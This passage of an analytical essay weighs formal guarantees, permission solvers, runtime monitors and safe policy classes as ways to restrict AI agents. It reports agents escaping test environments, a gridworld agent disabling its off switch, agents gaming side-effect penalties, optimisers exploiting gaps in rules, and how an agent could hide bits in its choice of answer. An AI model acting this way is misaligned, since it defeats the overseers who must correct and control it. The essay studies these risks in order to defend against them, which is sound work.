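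The opposite error, including a transition that can't happen, does much less damage because it only makes the proof more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure what an action does can therefore over-approximate, as with the cart's slipping brakes, by letting the model allow several results or all of them. This is the main answer in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is imprecise but accurate, which is enough for many proofs.

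But if engineers apply this caution to everything, the proof fails for every agent. One critic, who attended the workshop where the framework's authors drafted their paper, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. That objection is clearly too strong for a file system, but it may not be for a human body.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that would work only with a proof of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds answered that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single stripped-down cell covered 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has around 36 trillion cells and an infection can last for years. Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need this much detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins can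 let it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surface, checking every pair would take 90,000 small simulations. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts.

This is a good example of over-approximation, but it also shows how easily a model can omit a transition. A DNA sequence can hurt people without helping a virus into their cells, for example by coding for a toxin or for a virus that destroys crops. The test could catch every virus that infects people and still miss many of the sequences that harm them.

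Steve Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He proposed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others. This requires a competent board and a tamper-proof machine, but no model of the body. It is also narrower than the example in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI system verifies whether a given sequence's risk stays below a limit.

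### How wrong the model may be

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This has the same form as the survival bound for repeated risks, with model error in place of the hazard. The formula is correct, but nobody can determine ε by inspecting the model, and ε also depends on the agent. A clumsy agent might never change the retention setting, while one that searches hard for ways to save disk space would probably find it, so the same model can be adequate for the first agent and useless for the second.

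Some omissions involve physical details below the level that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In a well-known weakness called Rowhammer, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can flip bits in the next row. A model in which reading memory never changes its contents omits this transition. AI agents have also found gaps in their environments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments.

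A *runtime monitor* can catch some of these errors. It compares what happens with what the model predicts, and hands control to a trusted backup when the two disagree. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks that condition. The critic from the workshop had objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. However, the monitor may detect an error too late, since the first observation that contradicts the office agent's model could be an empty database.

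Ammann describes a design that relies less on long predictions. The verifier checks that after the next two steps the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than proving that an advanced controller is always safe. If the backup couldn't, it takes over immediately. The model of the advanced controller has to be right for only two steps at a time, though the backup's model must be right for the whole recovery.

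### Proofs about permission rules

Permissions are a more promising subject than viruses because people write them and computers can read them. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) takes a technique that engineers had already used on access rules at Amazon Web Services and extends it to long-running agents.

The basic question is one of containment. Write P(x) for "the rules permit request x" and B(x) for "request x stays within the boundary that the operator has set". A program called a solver looks for a request x such that

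P(x) is true and B(x) is false.

The solver either proves that the rules allow no request the boundary forbids, even if there are infinitely many possible requests, or produces an example of one they do allow. Suppose the office agent asks for permission to change anything in the invoices folder, and the boundary forbids deleting records. The solver might return the request "delete invoice 1", because "change anything" also covers deletion. A human reviewer with many permission requests to approve could easily miss that.

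NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in sealed-off environments, includes a tool of this kind. It checks only whether "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's boundaries. Suppose the company narrows the rule so that the agent can update invoices but not delete them, and the solver finds no violation. The agent can still replace every field of an invoice with a blank. The proof covers which requests the rules permit, not what the database does when it receives them.

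The proof also does not show that anything enforces the rules. In NVIDIA's design, a separate supervisor outside the agent's environment enforces them by checking outgoing requests, and it can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. If a badly designed service deletes a file when it receives a read request, the supervisor will still let the request through because the rules allow it.

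Whether an action is safe can also depend on what came before it. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but sending an email after reading the file may leak its contents. A rule that judges each request separately can't express this. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists rules about the order of events as future work. Raman's main reason for using Cedar is that comparing two sets of its rules is *decidable*, meaning that a program can always work out how they compare. The halting problem makes this impossible for programs in general, so the designers of such a language have to limit what its rules can express.

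AI agents now write some of these rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar solver for another rule language and gives a good reason to use one: an agent may write rules that fit the existing tests but fail on everything else. A proof removes that danger, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

### When proofs become cheap

That decision is becoming the harder part of the work. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a shortage of people who can write proofs will probably not limit this field for long.

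In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and a secure messaging client, and that a proof tool confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the code. Supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects. A proof tool checks code only against the properties someone has stated, so it can pass a program that does the wrong thing if no stated property rules it out.

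The largest public effort to build on the framework has changed course for related reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It hoped to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In late 2025 it dropped plans to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning, because it now expected many of the abilities that team would have developed to arrive soon by default (ARIA, 2025).

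Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan starts with cybersecurity, where there is some evidence of success. Verified components from an earlier American military programme, including a small operating-system core called seL4, held up under sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The Safeguarded AI programme ends in 2027, so it is too early to judge its wider ambition.

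Ammann expects that as computers take over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Part of the programme is therefore to find ways to show people surprising consequences of what they have written. Another part is to work out how organisations can share proofs, since whoever receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it describes the system in question and not a different one. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI systems can help with verification, since this still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The plan therefore requires some trust in training at the start, although it aims to replace that trust with proof.

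### What belongs on the list

The transitions missing from the model are facts about the world, which engineers can in principle discover. Listing the unsafe states also requires judging what is bad. If that took as much knowledge of human values as writing a good objective, restricting states would have little advantage over training on objectives.

Ammann replies that the list only has to mark parts of the state space as acceptable or unacceptable for one particular job, and that it can forbid far more than necessary. Suppose the company's systems could end up in 1,000 arrangements, and its engineers understand 50 of them well enough to know they are safe. The engineers can permit those 50 and forbid the other 950 without working out which of them are harmful. An objective has to score all 1,000, and an optimiser will find any harmful arrangement that scores too high.

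This advantage is real but smaller than it first appears, because an objective that ranked all 950 doubtful arrangements last would contain the same knowledge as the list. A cautious list therefore takes less knowledge than a good objective, which has to rank the best outcome first. It takes about as much knowledge as an objective that is merely safe, but adds enforcement.

A list of unsafe states can also leave a system with no permitted action. Suppose a manager insists that the company must never lose a customer's record, and the law requires it to erase a record when the customer asks. If both failures are on the list, then after such a request it is unsafe either to keep the record or to erase it. Halting doesn't help, because the record is still there. Someone has to make a value judgment about which rule takes priority.

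### Deleted, altered, or given away

The office agent's records can come to harm in ways that are much harder to define than deletion.

*Deletion* itself is easy. A program can check whether every record still exists.

*Alteration* is harder to guard against. Suppose the agent changes one digit of a supplier's bank account number. The record still looks normal, and the company will pay a stranger. A cautious rule would forbid all changes to existing records and let the agent only add new versions, with the old ones kept in storage that it can't write to. This takes more disk space, but no record is lost for good. The agent can still add a false new version, though, and the database doesn't contain the fact that would show it to be false, which is the account the supplier really has. To put "the latest record is false" on the list, the company would need to define the system's state so that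 it includes the supplier's real account as well as the database.

*Persuasion* is harder still. Suppose the agent convinces the owner that the records are worthless, and the owner, who has every right to delete them, does so. The files end up exactly as they would if the owner had freely decided to close the business. No list of forbidden file arrangements can separate the two cases, because the difference is in how the owner reached the decision.

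Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. This works badly for modelling the owner. If the set includes deleting the records, they can be lost whatever the agent does, so the proof fails even for an agent that is switched off. Leaving deletion out of the set means assuming that nobody can talk the owner into it.

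A more sensible specification would limit how much the agent raises the probability of the loss compared with doing nothing. Ammann mentions specifications of this form. But checking one requires knowing how the agent's messages affect the owner, and the set of behaviours was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A commenter on Ammann's earlier post asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann concedes much of the point in the post itself, recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

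Engineers can limit the channel instead of modelling the person. Ammann proposes asking an AI system only for answers that are provably correct and provably unique. The system can only give the one right answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its choice per answer. The limit is looser if a task has many acceptable answers. An agent that picks among 1,024 equally good delivery schedules can hide 10 bits in its choice. Over 10,000 schedules, that is about 12 kilobytes, or several pages of text. A hidden message can do harm only if someone decodes it, so this is mainly a worry about agents that pass messages to one another. An office agent that writes ordinary emails has a far wider channel, which uniqueness proofs cannot narrow.

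A simpler defence is for the company to keep every deleted record for 30 days, whoever deleted it. This requires no theory of persuasion. It makes an irreversible state reversible for those 30 days, but relies on the owner or somebody else having second thoughts within that time.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If someone bans a bad plan without changing why the system scored it highly, the system will switch to the best-scoring plan that the ban doesn't cover, which is often similar to the banned one. AI safety researchers call this replacement the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

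Take the office agent whose reward depends on freeing disk space. It might have these plans:

| Plan | Space freed | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 100 GB | Lost |
| Move them to a temporary folder that empties every week | 99 GB | Lost within a week |
| Replace each record with a blank one | 98 GB | Lost |
| Shrink the scanned documents until nobody can read them | 80 GB | Mostly lost |
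| Remove exact duplicates | 20 GB | Intact |

If the company bans deletion, the agent uses the temporary folder. If the company bans that too, the agent writes blanks. The company needs four bans to get the plan it wanted. Unless somebody foresees each workaround, the company learns of it by losing records.

Foresight has to be very good to be enough. Suppose 20 bad plans score higher than the best harmless one, and a reviewer has an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting each in advance. The reviewer has a 12 per cent chance of spotting all 20, and on average misses two. If two remain among 1,000 permitted plans, an agent that chose at random would pick one of them about 0.2 per cent of the time, but an optimiser would pick one because they score higher than any harmless plan. A list of patches that protects well against accidents can therefore give almost no protection against an optimiser.

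A complete safe set answers the objection. Suppose the rule is that every record must remain readable and unchanged, and a shield blocks any action that breaks the rule or makes breaking it unavoidable. The shield stops the agent from deleting, blanking or shrinking records, even if nobody listed those actions individually. It lets the agent move records to the temporary folder only if they are returned before the folder is emptied. The agent's best remaining plan is to remove duplicates. The objective is as flawed as before, but every state it can lead to here is acceptable, as with the mechanical lock on the railway switches.

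However, the rule answers the objection only if it is complete, covering routes through people as well as routes through the file system. If the agent can write to the owner, for example, the nearest unblocked strategy may be to send a persuasive email about the cost of storage.

It helps to list what the system may do instead of what it may not, because any unforeseen action is then forbidden by default. NVIDIA denies access by default and grants it for the declared task. OpenAI had warned that GPT-5.6 might do the opposite and treat any action as permitted unless someone had prohibited it. But a permission can still be broad, such as permission to send email.

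Patches are still useful when the harm is reversible, the bad plans are few and the agent isn't searching hard. Most software security works this way, and companies survive because they can usually restore what they lose. If a disaster can't be undone, there may be no chance to add another patch after the agent finds the first unblocked strategy.

### Specifications that go out of date

A list of unsafe states that is complete today may not stay complete. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed specification of human values will fail as systems grow more capable, because of three problems that make one another worse. First, facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking can respect them all. Third, a capable system changes the world until the specification's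 words no longer mean what they did when people wrote them.

The third reason matters most for restriction. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get a user's consent before any important action. At first, consent means the user says yes. But as the assistant becomes part of the user's life, the user comes to trust it and says yes to things they would once have refused. As in the office case of the persuaded owner, the assistant still satisfies the rule as written, but the rule no longer protects what it was meant to protect.

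The argument is much less convincing for a requirement like "every record must remain readable". Its meaning will be the same in ten years, however capable the agent becomes, and so will that of many ordinary but valuable requirements about files, voltages and distances. Spizzirri's argument is about specifications of value, and he accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that someone monitors from outside. He also does not claim to have proved that no fixed specification could work.

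Spizzirri's remedy is a specification that keeps changing in response to the system it governs. This creates a new difficulty for restriction, because if the agent's conduct can influence the list of unsafe states, an optimiser that can't break a rule may get the rule loosened instead. The verifier then has to treat the rules as part of the state, alongside the files, and check which sequences of actions lead to a looser rule.

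As a compromise, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a certificate can cover a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. People can then regularly revise the model and the list, which stay fixed during each period. This deals with slow change better than fast change, because a yearly review comes too late if the agent can alter its surroundings in an afternoon.

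### Whether any control can last

Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that no method can keep a sufficiently advanced system under control. The argument rests on logical, mathematical and computational grounds, including that some truths have no proof and some problems have no general method of solution. But Haider defines complete control as full predictability of the system's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and restriction doesn't require full predictability. A shield that blocks every delete command works even if no one can predict when the agent will try one. The limits on general methods also don't rule out proofs about particular systems, just as the halting problem doesn't rule out proofs that particular programs halt.

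A less formal argument is that selection will eventually produce an AI system that escapes its controls, just as bacteria eventually evolve resistance to a drug. AI systems come in many versions, their developers keep changing them, and the versions that slip past controls will spread more widely than those that don't. This argument has some force for the world's AI systems as a whole, but less for any one of them, because selection needs variants that can copy themselves, and a restriction can block copying. How quickly the process would work also depends on how often variants appear and how many get through, and neither number can be derived from the argument alone.

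The more ordinary threat is that people maintain every restriction and may decide to remove it. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a new administrator, tired of deleting files by hand, restores the office agent's delete rights. The proof that the agent can't delete anything was correct for the model, but the model didn't include administrators. The restriction has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty. If the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent, every restriction of this kind eventually fails, as the pessimists claim. But a company that needs the agent for three years can reasonably care more about the 94 per cent chance that the restriction lasts that long, and can raise that chance by requiring two people to approve the change.

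## What restriction costs, and how it combines with training

A company can nearly always make its agent safe by permitting it only to stop, as Baheri and Wei's halt-only filter does. This works whatever the agent's abilities and aims, as long as stopping is harmless, but the company could get the same result by not using the agent. A restriction is worth having only if the agent can still do most of the work the company wanted it for.

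### What the company gives up

Suppose the office agent does 10,000 tasks a year, and 500 of them involve deleting something, such as a duplicate invoice or a customer's file that the customer wants erased. With delete rights, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of losing all the records during the year. Without them, an employee has to do the 500 deletions, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each. Most companies would accept that. If the agent prepared each deletion and the employee spent half a minute approving it, the employee's work would take just over four hours. But someone who approves 500 requests at that speed may approve a wrong one, which brings back some of the risk.

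The loss is larger when deletion is one step in a longer job. An agent merging two customer lists can find the duplicates but can't remove them, so every later step has to wait.

A general-purpose assistant loses more from restriction than a narrow controller does. Suppose an assistant has 50 kinds of action and each task needs ten of them, picked at random. Removing five kinds at random blocks 69 per cent of tasks, because a task can be done only if it needs none of the five. A narrow controller needs the same ten kinds every time, so its engineers can remove the other 40 and lose nothing. In practice, engineers would remove the assistant's least used kinds first, which would block fewer tasks. But people buy a general-purpose assistant partly for tasks that nobody has listed yet, and nobody can say which actions those tasks will need.

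Restrictions on language also tend to block more than they are meant to. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how filters meant to remove toxic language also suppress harmless expressions.

In AI safety research, the *safety tax* is what a developer gives up for safety. Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. AI systems at the level of 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, but a plan to build only such systems would fail because many developers would go on building better ones. They add that developers might not use provably safe systems that perform too poorly.

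A restriction that makes agents much less useful can also reduce safety, because fewer companies may adopt it. Suppose each unrestricted agent carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster per year. If a strict restriction removes the risk entirely but only a fifth of companies adopt it, the average risk is still 0.8 per cent. If four fifths adopt a looser restriction that leaves a 0.1 per cent risk, the average falls to 0.28 per cent. The strict restriction would be the safer of the two if a law required it and companies obeyed.

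### Whether a new action can be provably harmless

A more basic worry is that restriction excludes the most valuable actions. Proving that an action is harmless requires predicting its effects, and an action with fully predictable effects seems unlikely to lead to a discovery.

But an action can use a new method and still have familiar effects. Suppose the office agent finds a way of matching payments to invoices that no accountant has thought of. If it only reads the records and writes its matches to a separate file, the proof that the records stay intact still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the agent matches them. Similarly, an agent can write a faster version of a program, and a checker can prove that it always gives the same output as the original.

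This doesn't work when the value lies in effects that nobody can model yet. A new drug is useful because of what it does in the body, and no model of the body is good enough to prove that the drug does nothing else. Sometimes the system can first try the new action where failure doesn't matter. The office agent can test a new clean-up method on a copy of the records, and proving that the test can't affect the originals doesn't require knowing how the method works. But this kind of test isn't possible on a patient or an economy, because neither can be copied.

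Ideas are a difficult case. If an agent writes out a new way to make a toxic chemical, no file changes, but a reader may follow the instructions. The proof that the agent's files are safe remains correct because its model doesn't include the resulting harm. Much of a new idea's value also comes from what people do with it, so a model that covers only the files leaves out most of the benefit and danger.

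### Shaping motivations and shaping options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the choice between restricting an AI agent and trusting it is too stark. He distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an agent wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. Training on an objective is a form of motivation control, and restricting the reachable states is a form of option control.

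In his view, the debate concentrates too much on agents that people could trust with any amount of power and on safeguards that hold however bad an agent's motives are. Most of what keeps people in line lies between these extremes. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and the crime rate depends on both.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an employee considers stealing by hacking her company's payment system. Some invented numbers illustrate how two weak safeguards can work together. Suppose she values the money at 100 points, getting caught at −50 and staying honest at 10. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the theft is worth 85 points to her, so she steals. If better security lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the theft is worth 25 points, which is still more than honesty. If the security stays weak but she has scruples that subtract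 40 points from the theft's value, the theft is worth 45 points, and she still steals. With both safeguards, it is worth −15 points, so she stays honest, even though the security fails half the time and a large enough expected gain would outweigh her scruples.

This balance does not hold for a sufficiently powerful agent. Carlsmith points out that an AI system able to take over the world easily, by many different routes, could ignore the consequences of failure and pick a route that its scruples happen not to rule out. He thinks such a system is worryingly plausible but not inevitable.

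### Multiplying two imperfect safeguards

Suppose training leaves an agent that attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a constraint that, in tests, fails to stop one attempt in 1,000. The chance of harm in a single task is

P(attempt) × P(the constraint fails, given an attempt).

The chance of harm is one in a million if the constraint's failures are unrelated to where the agent attempts harm. But the second factor depends on the attempts this agent makes, which may not resemble those in the tests. If the agent attempts harm mainly where the constraint is weak, that factor approaches one, and the chance of harm approaches one in 1,000, the same as with no constraint.

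| Share of attempts that the constraint fails to stop | Chance of harm per task | Chance of harm in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independence) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 99.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |

Accidents probably belong near the top of the table, because an agent that makes a mistake usually issues an ordinary delete command, which a permission system handles well. Learning moves the agent down the table. If blocked attempts earn nothing and successful ones earn points, training reinforces only the attempts that get through, and the agent comes to rely on the nearest unblocked strategy. A gap shared by the training examples and the permission rules has the same effect without any learning. For example, if nobody thought about the setting that controls how long the database keeps old records,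 neither will cover it.

Directly measuring the share of attempts that breach the constraint takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below 1 per cent, a company needs about 300 attempts without a breach, and this agent makes that many in about 300,000 tasks. The attempt rate can also change once the constraint is in place. Yun and colleagues' quadrotors, for example, never learned to avoid the ceiling because an enforced layer kept them away from it.

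Combining safeguards of any kind helps less when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques, most of them forms of training, against seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these causes. So they recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even over more reliable ones.

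Enforced restriction is a good candidate because a file permission still works when human raters misjudge a model's answers. For the agent above, even a constraint that let through one harmful attempt in 100 would lower the risk to one in 100,000, provided its failures were independent of the cases in which the agent attempts harm. A second training method that failed in the same cases as the first wouldn't lower the risk.

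### Learning only among safe policies

Another way to combine the two is to let training choose only among policies that are all safe, so that it no longer matters what the agent attempts. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tried this on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly to a point and hover there. Their learner doesn't set the thrust directly. It picks from a fixed table of controllers, each of which is a formula that turns the drone's current errors in position, speed and so on into a correction. The controllers differ in how strongly they correct each error. The table must satisfy

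F(x, a) ∈ X for every state x in X and every controller a in the table,

where X is the safe set and F(x, a) is the next state. The safe set is then invariant under any sequence of choices, even a random one. The objective affects only how well the drone flies.

This condition is stricter than a shield's because the same list of actions must be safe everywhere, whereas a shield can permit an action in some states and block it in others. For the cart on the track that ends at a drop, speeding up and holding speed are each dangerous in some safe state, so only braking would stay on the list and the cart would never set off. The method works because the items in the table are rules that depend on the state. One rule for the cart could be "speed up if the next state is still safe, and otherwise brake", which builds the shield's check into the action itself.

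Tsai and colleagues tested the trained policy, two versions of it that sometimes chose a controller at random, and a policy that always chose at random. Each policy made 40 flights, and each flight lasted ten seconds, divided into 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Average reward | Average number of switches | Steepest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
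| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

No flight broke a safety limit. The random policy received the lowest reward, partly because the reward deducts points for switching controllers, but it kept the drone almost as level as the trained policy did. This is what the theory predicts, although 40 flights without a violation are, on their own, evidence only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent.

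However, the proof has a gap. It shows that each controller has a safe set when used alone, and the shape of that set depends on the controller. Tsai and colleagues then assert that a single set is safe under all the controllers, but they don't prove that the drone stays in it while the learner switches between them.

Switching between controllers can make errors grow without limit, even when each controller works well alone. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a drone's error. Controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Using either one twice in a row removes the error. But if the learner alternates between them, starting with A from (0, 1), the error doubles at each step, going to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), and passes 1,000 after ten steps.

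Engineers can rule this out by finding one measure of error that every controller in the table reduces, or by making the learner keep each controller for long enough before switching. The paper mentions a minimum holding time, but the random policy switched 987 times in 1,000 steps, so any minimum must have been very short. The drone stayed within its limits anyway, so its table probably doesn't have this problem, but the trials don't prove that. The training reward also included large penalties for unsafe states, which a complete proof would have made unnecessary.

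### Putting reachability into the objective

An older approach leaves every action available but penalizes the agent for making other states unreachable. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to prevent side effects, meaning damage that the task doesn't require. A robot crossing a room shouldn't break a vase it could walk around, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking either one. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette if it is larger than the reward lost by taking a short detour and smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

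At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus c × d, where c is a weight that the designer chooses and

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}.

Here s is the current state and s′ is the *baseline*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the highest probability of reaching x from s under any policy. Another version gives less weight to slower routes. The penalty measures the average loss of reachability, and making some states easier to reach doesn't offset making others harder to reach.

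Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase is either intact or broken, which gives 20 states. Breaking the vase makes ten of them unreachable, so d is 0.5. If c is 10 and the penalty counts once, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the vase. It will take a detour that loses 2 points instead, but a similar penalty for breaking eggs won't stop it from making an omelette that earns 50 points.

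The penalty grows more and more slowly as the damage increases. Suppose the office agent has 1,000 irreplaceable records, each of which either exists or doesn't. Deleting one makes half of all possible states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Deleting all of them raises d to almost 1, less than twice as much. An agent with a good enough reason to delete one record would have very little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this if someone chose the weights well.

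The tests used *gridworlds*, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocked the way, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner, where it could not be moved again. An agent without a penalty took that route. So did an agent whose penalty depended only on whether the baseline state was still reachable, because moving the box at all made that state unreachable. The agents with relative reachability took the longer route and left the box where they could still move it.

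Two other rooms showed that an agent's behavior depends on the baseline, the state against which its effects are measured. In one, a customer in a restaurant was about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish away, because eating is irreversible. In the other, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so when doing nothing was the baseline, a rescued vase counted as a deviation. Some agents therefore rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt.

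Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, reported that relative reachability behaved correctly in both rooms when the baseline was doing nothing. According to the later version of the paper, this held only for some forms of the formula, and agents whose formula gave less credit for slow routes put the vase back.

The remedy came from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who built on the first version of the work in 2019 with a measure called *attainable utility*. It tracks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, instead of which states it could reach. They also changed the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues adopted that baseline, adjusted it to count delayed effects, and found that both measures then passed all three tests. These results are a best case, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight c using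 a score of true performance that the agent never saw and a real designer wouldn't have.

A further test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. With doing nothing as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under some versions of relative reachability. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach no states, so disabling the switch only adds reachable states, which these versions don't penalise. Penalising gains as well as losses in reachability fixed this, but it also discourages improvements.

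### From robots to language-model agents

Ramnauth and colleagues propose treating a deployed language model as engineers treat a robot. The model's state is the conversation so far and the condition of its tools, and its actions are messages and tool calls. An action is admissible if the system stays in the safe set no matter how the user and the surroundings respond.

The approach of Tsai and colleagues transfers quite well to tools. The company can let the office agent read records, add new versions and move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. No sequence of these actions loses a record immediately, whatever objective the model learned in training. Sending email isn't safe in every state, since the agent may have read something confidential, but the company can replace that action with the rule "send email only if nothing confidential has been read", which works the same way as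 the cart's rule for speeding up.

Restricting states works badly in conversation, where hardly any message is safe against every possible reply. Ramnauth and colleagues therefore rely on estimated scores. In one of their examples, a program rates a user's frustration at 0.82 and the empathy of the model's draft reply at 0.21. A rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.5, so the program sends the draft back. They acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee, because it works only as well as the estimates and the written rules.

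One of their own deployments used a tighter restriction. A robot that helped upset schoolchildren calm down took the content of its activities from templates, and the supervising program mainly controlled timing and transitions between activities. This design resembles a drone that chooses from a table of controllers, and it excludes much of the open-ended conversation people use language models for.

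Stopping isn't always harmless in conversation either. For a home robot that helped autistic adults practise small talk, the most important safe behaviour was often to do nothing, for instance when other people in the room were talking. But Ramnauth and colleagues also imagine a user who tells a support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. Silence could be the worst response there, so the agent has no safe default.

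Relative reachability is even harder to transfer. An exact calculation compares every pair of states, which means about a billion billion pairs for an agent described by 30 yes-or-no facts. Four facts give only 256 pairs, but a single fact such as "the records are intact" can't distinguish one lost record from a thousand. Doing nothing has a clear meaning for an office agent, unlike for a car on a winding road, where it means a crash. But to penalise a change that makes a clean-up program delete the records overnight, the calculation has to simulate that program. It therefore needs the same complete world model as a proof, yet produces only a penalty, which a high enough reward will outweigh.
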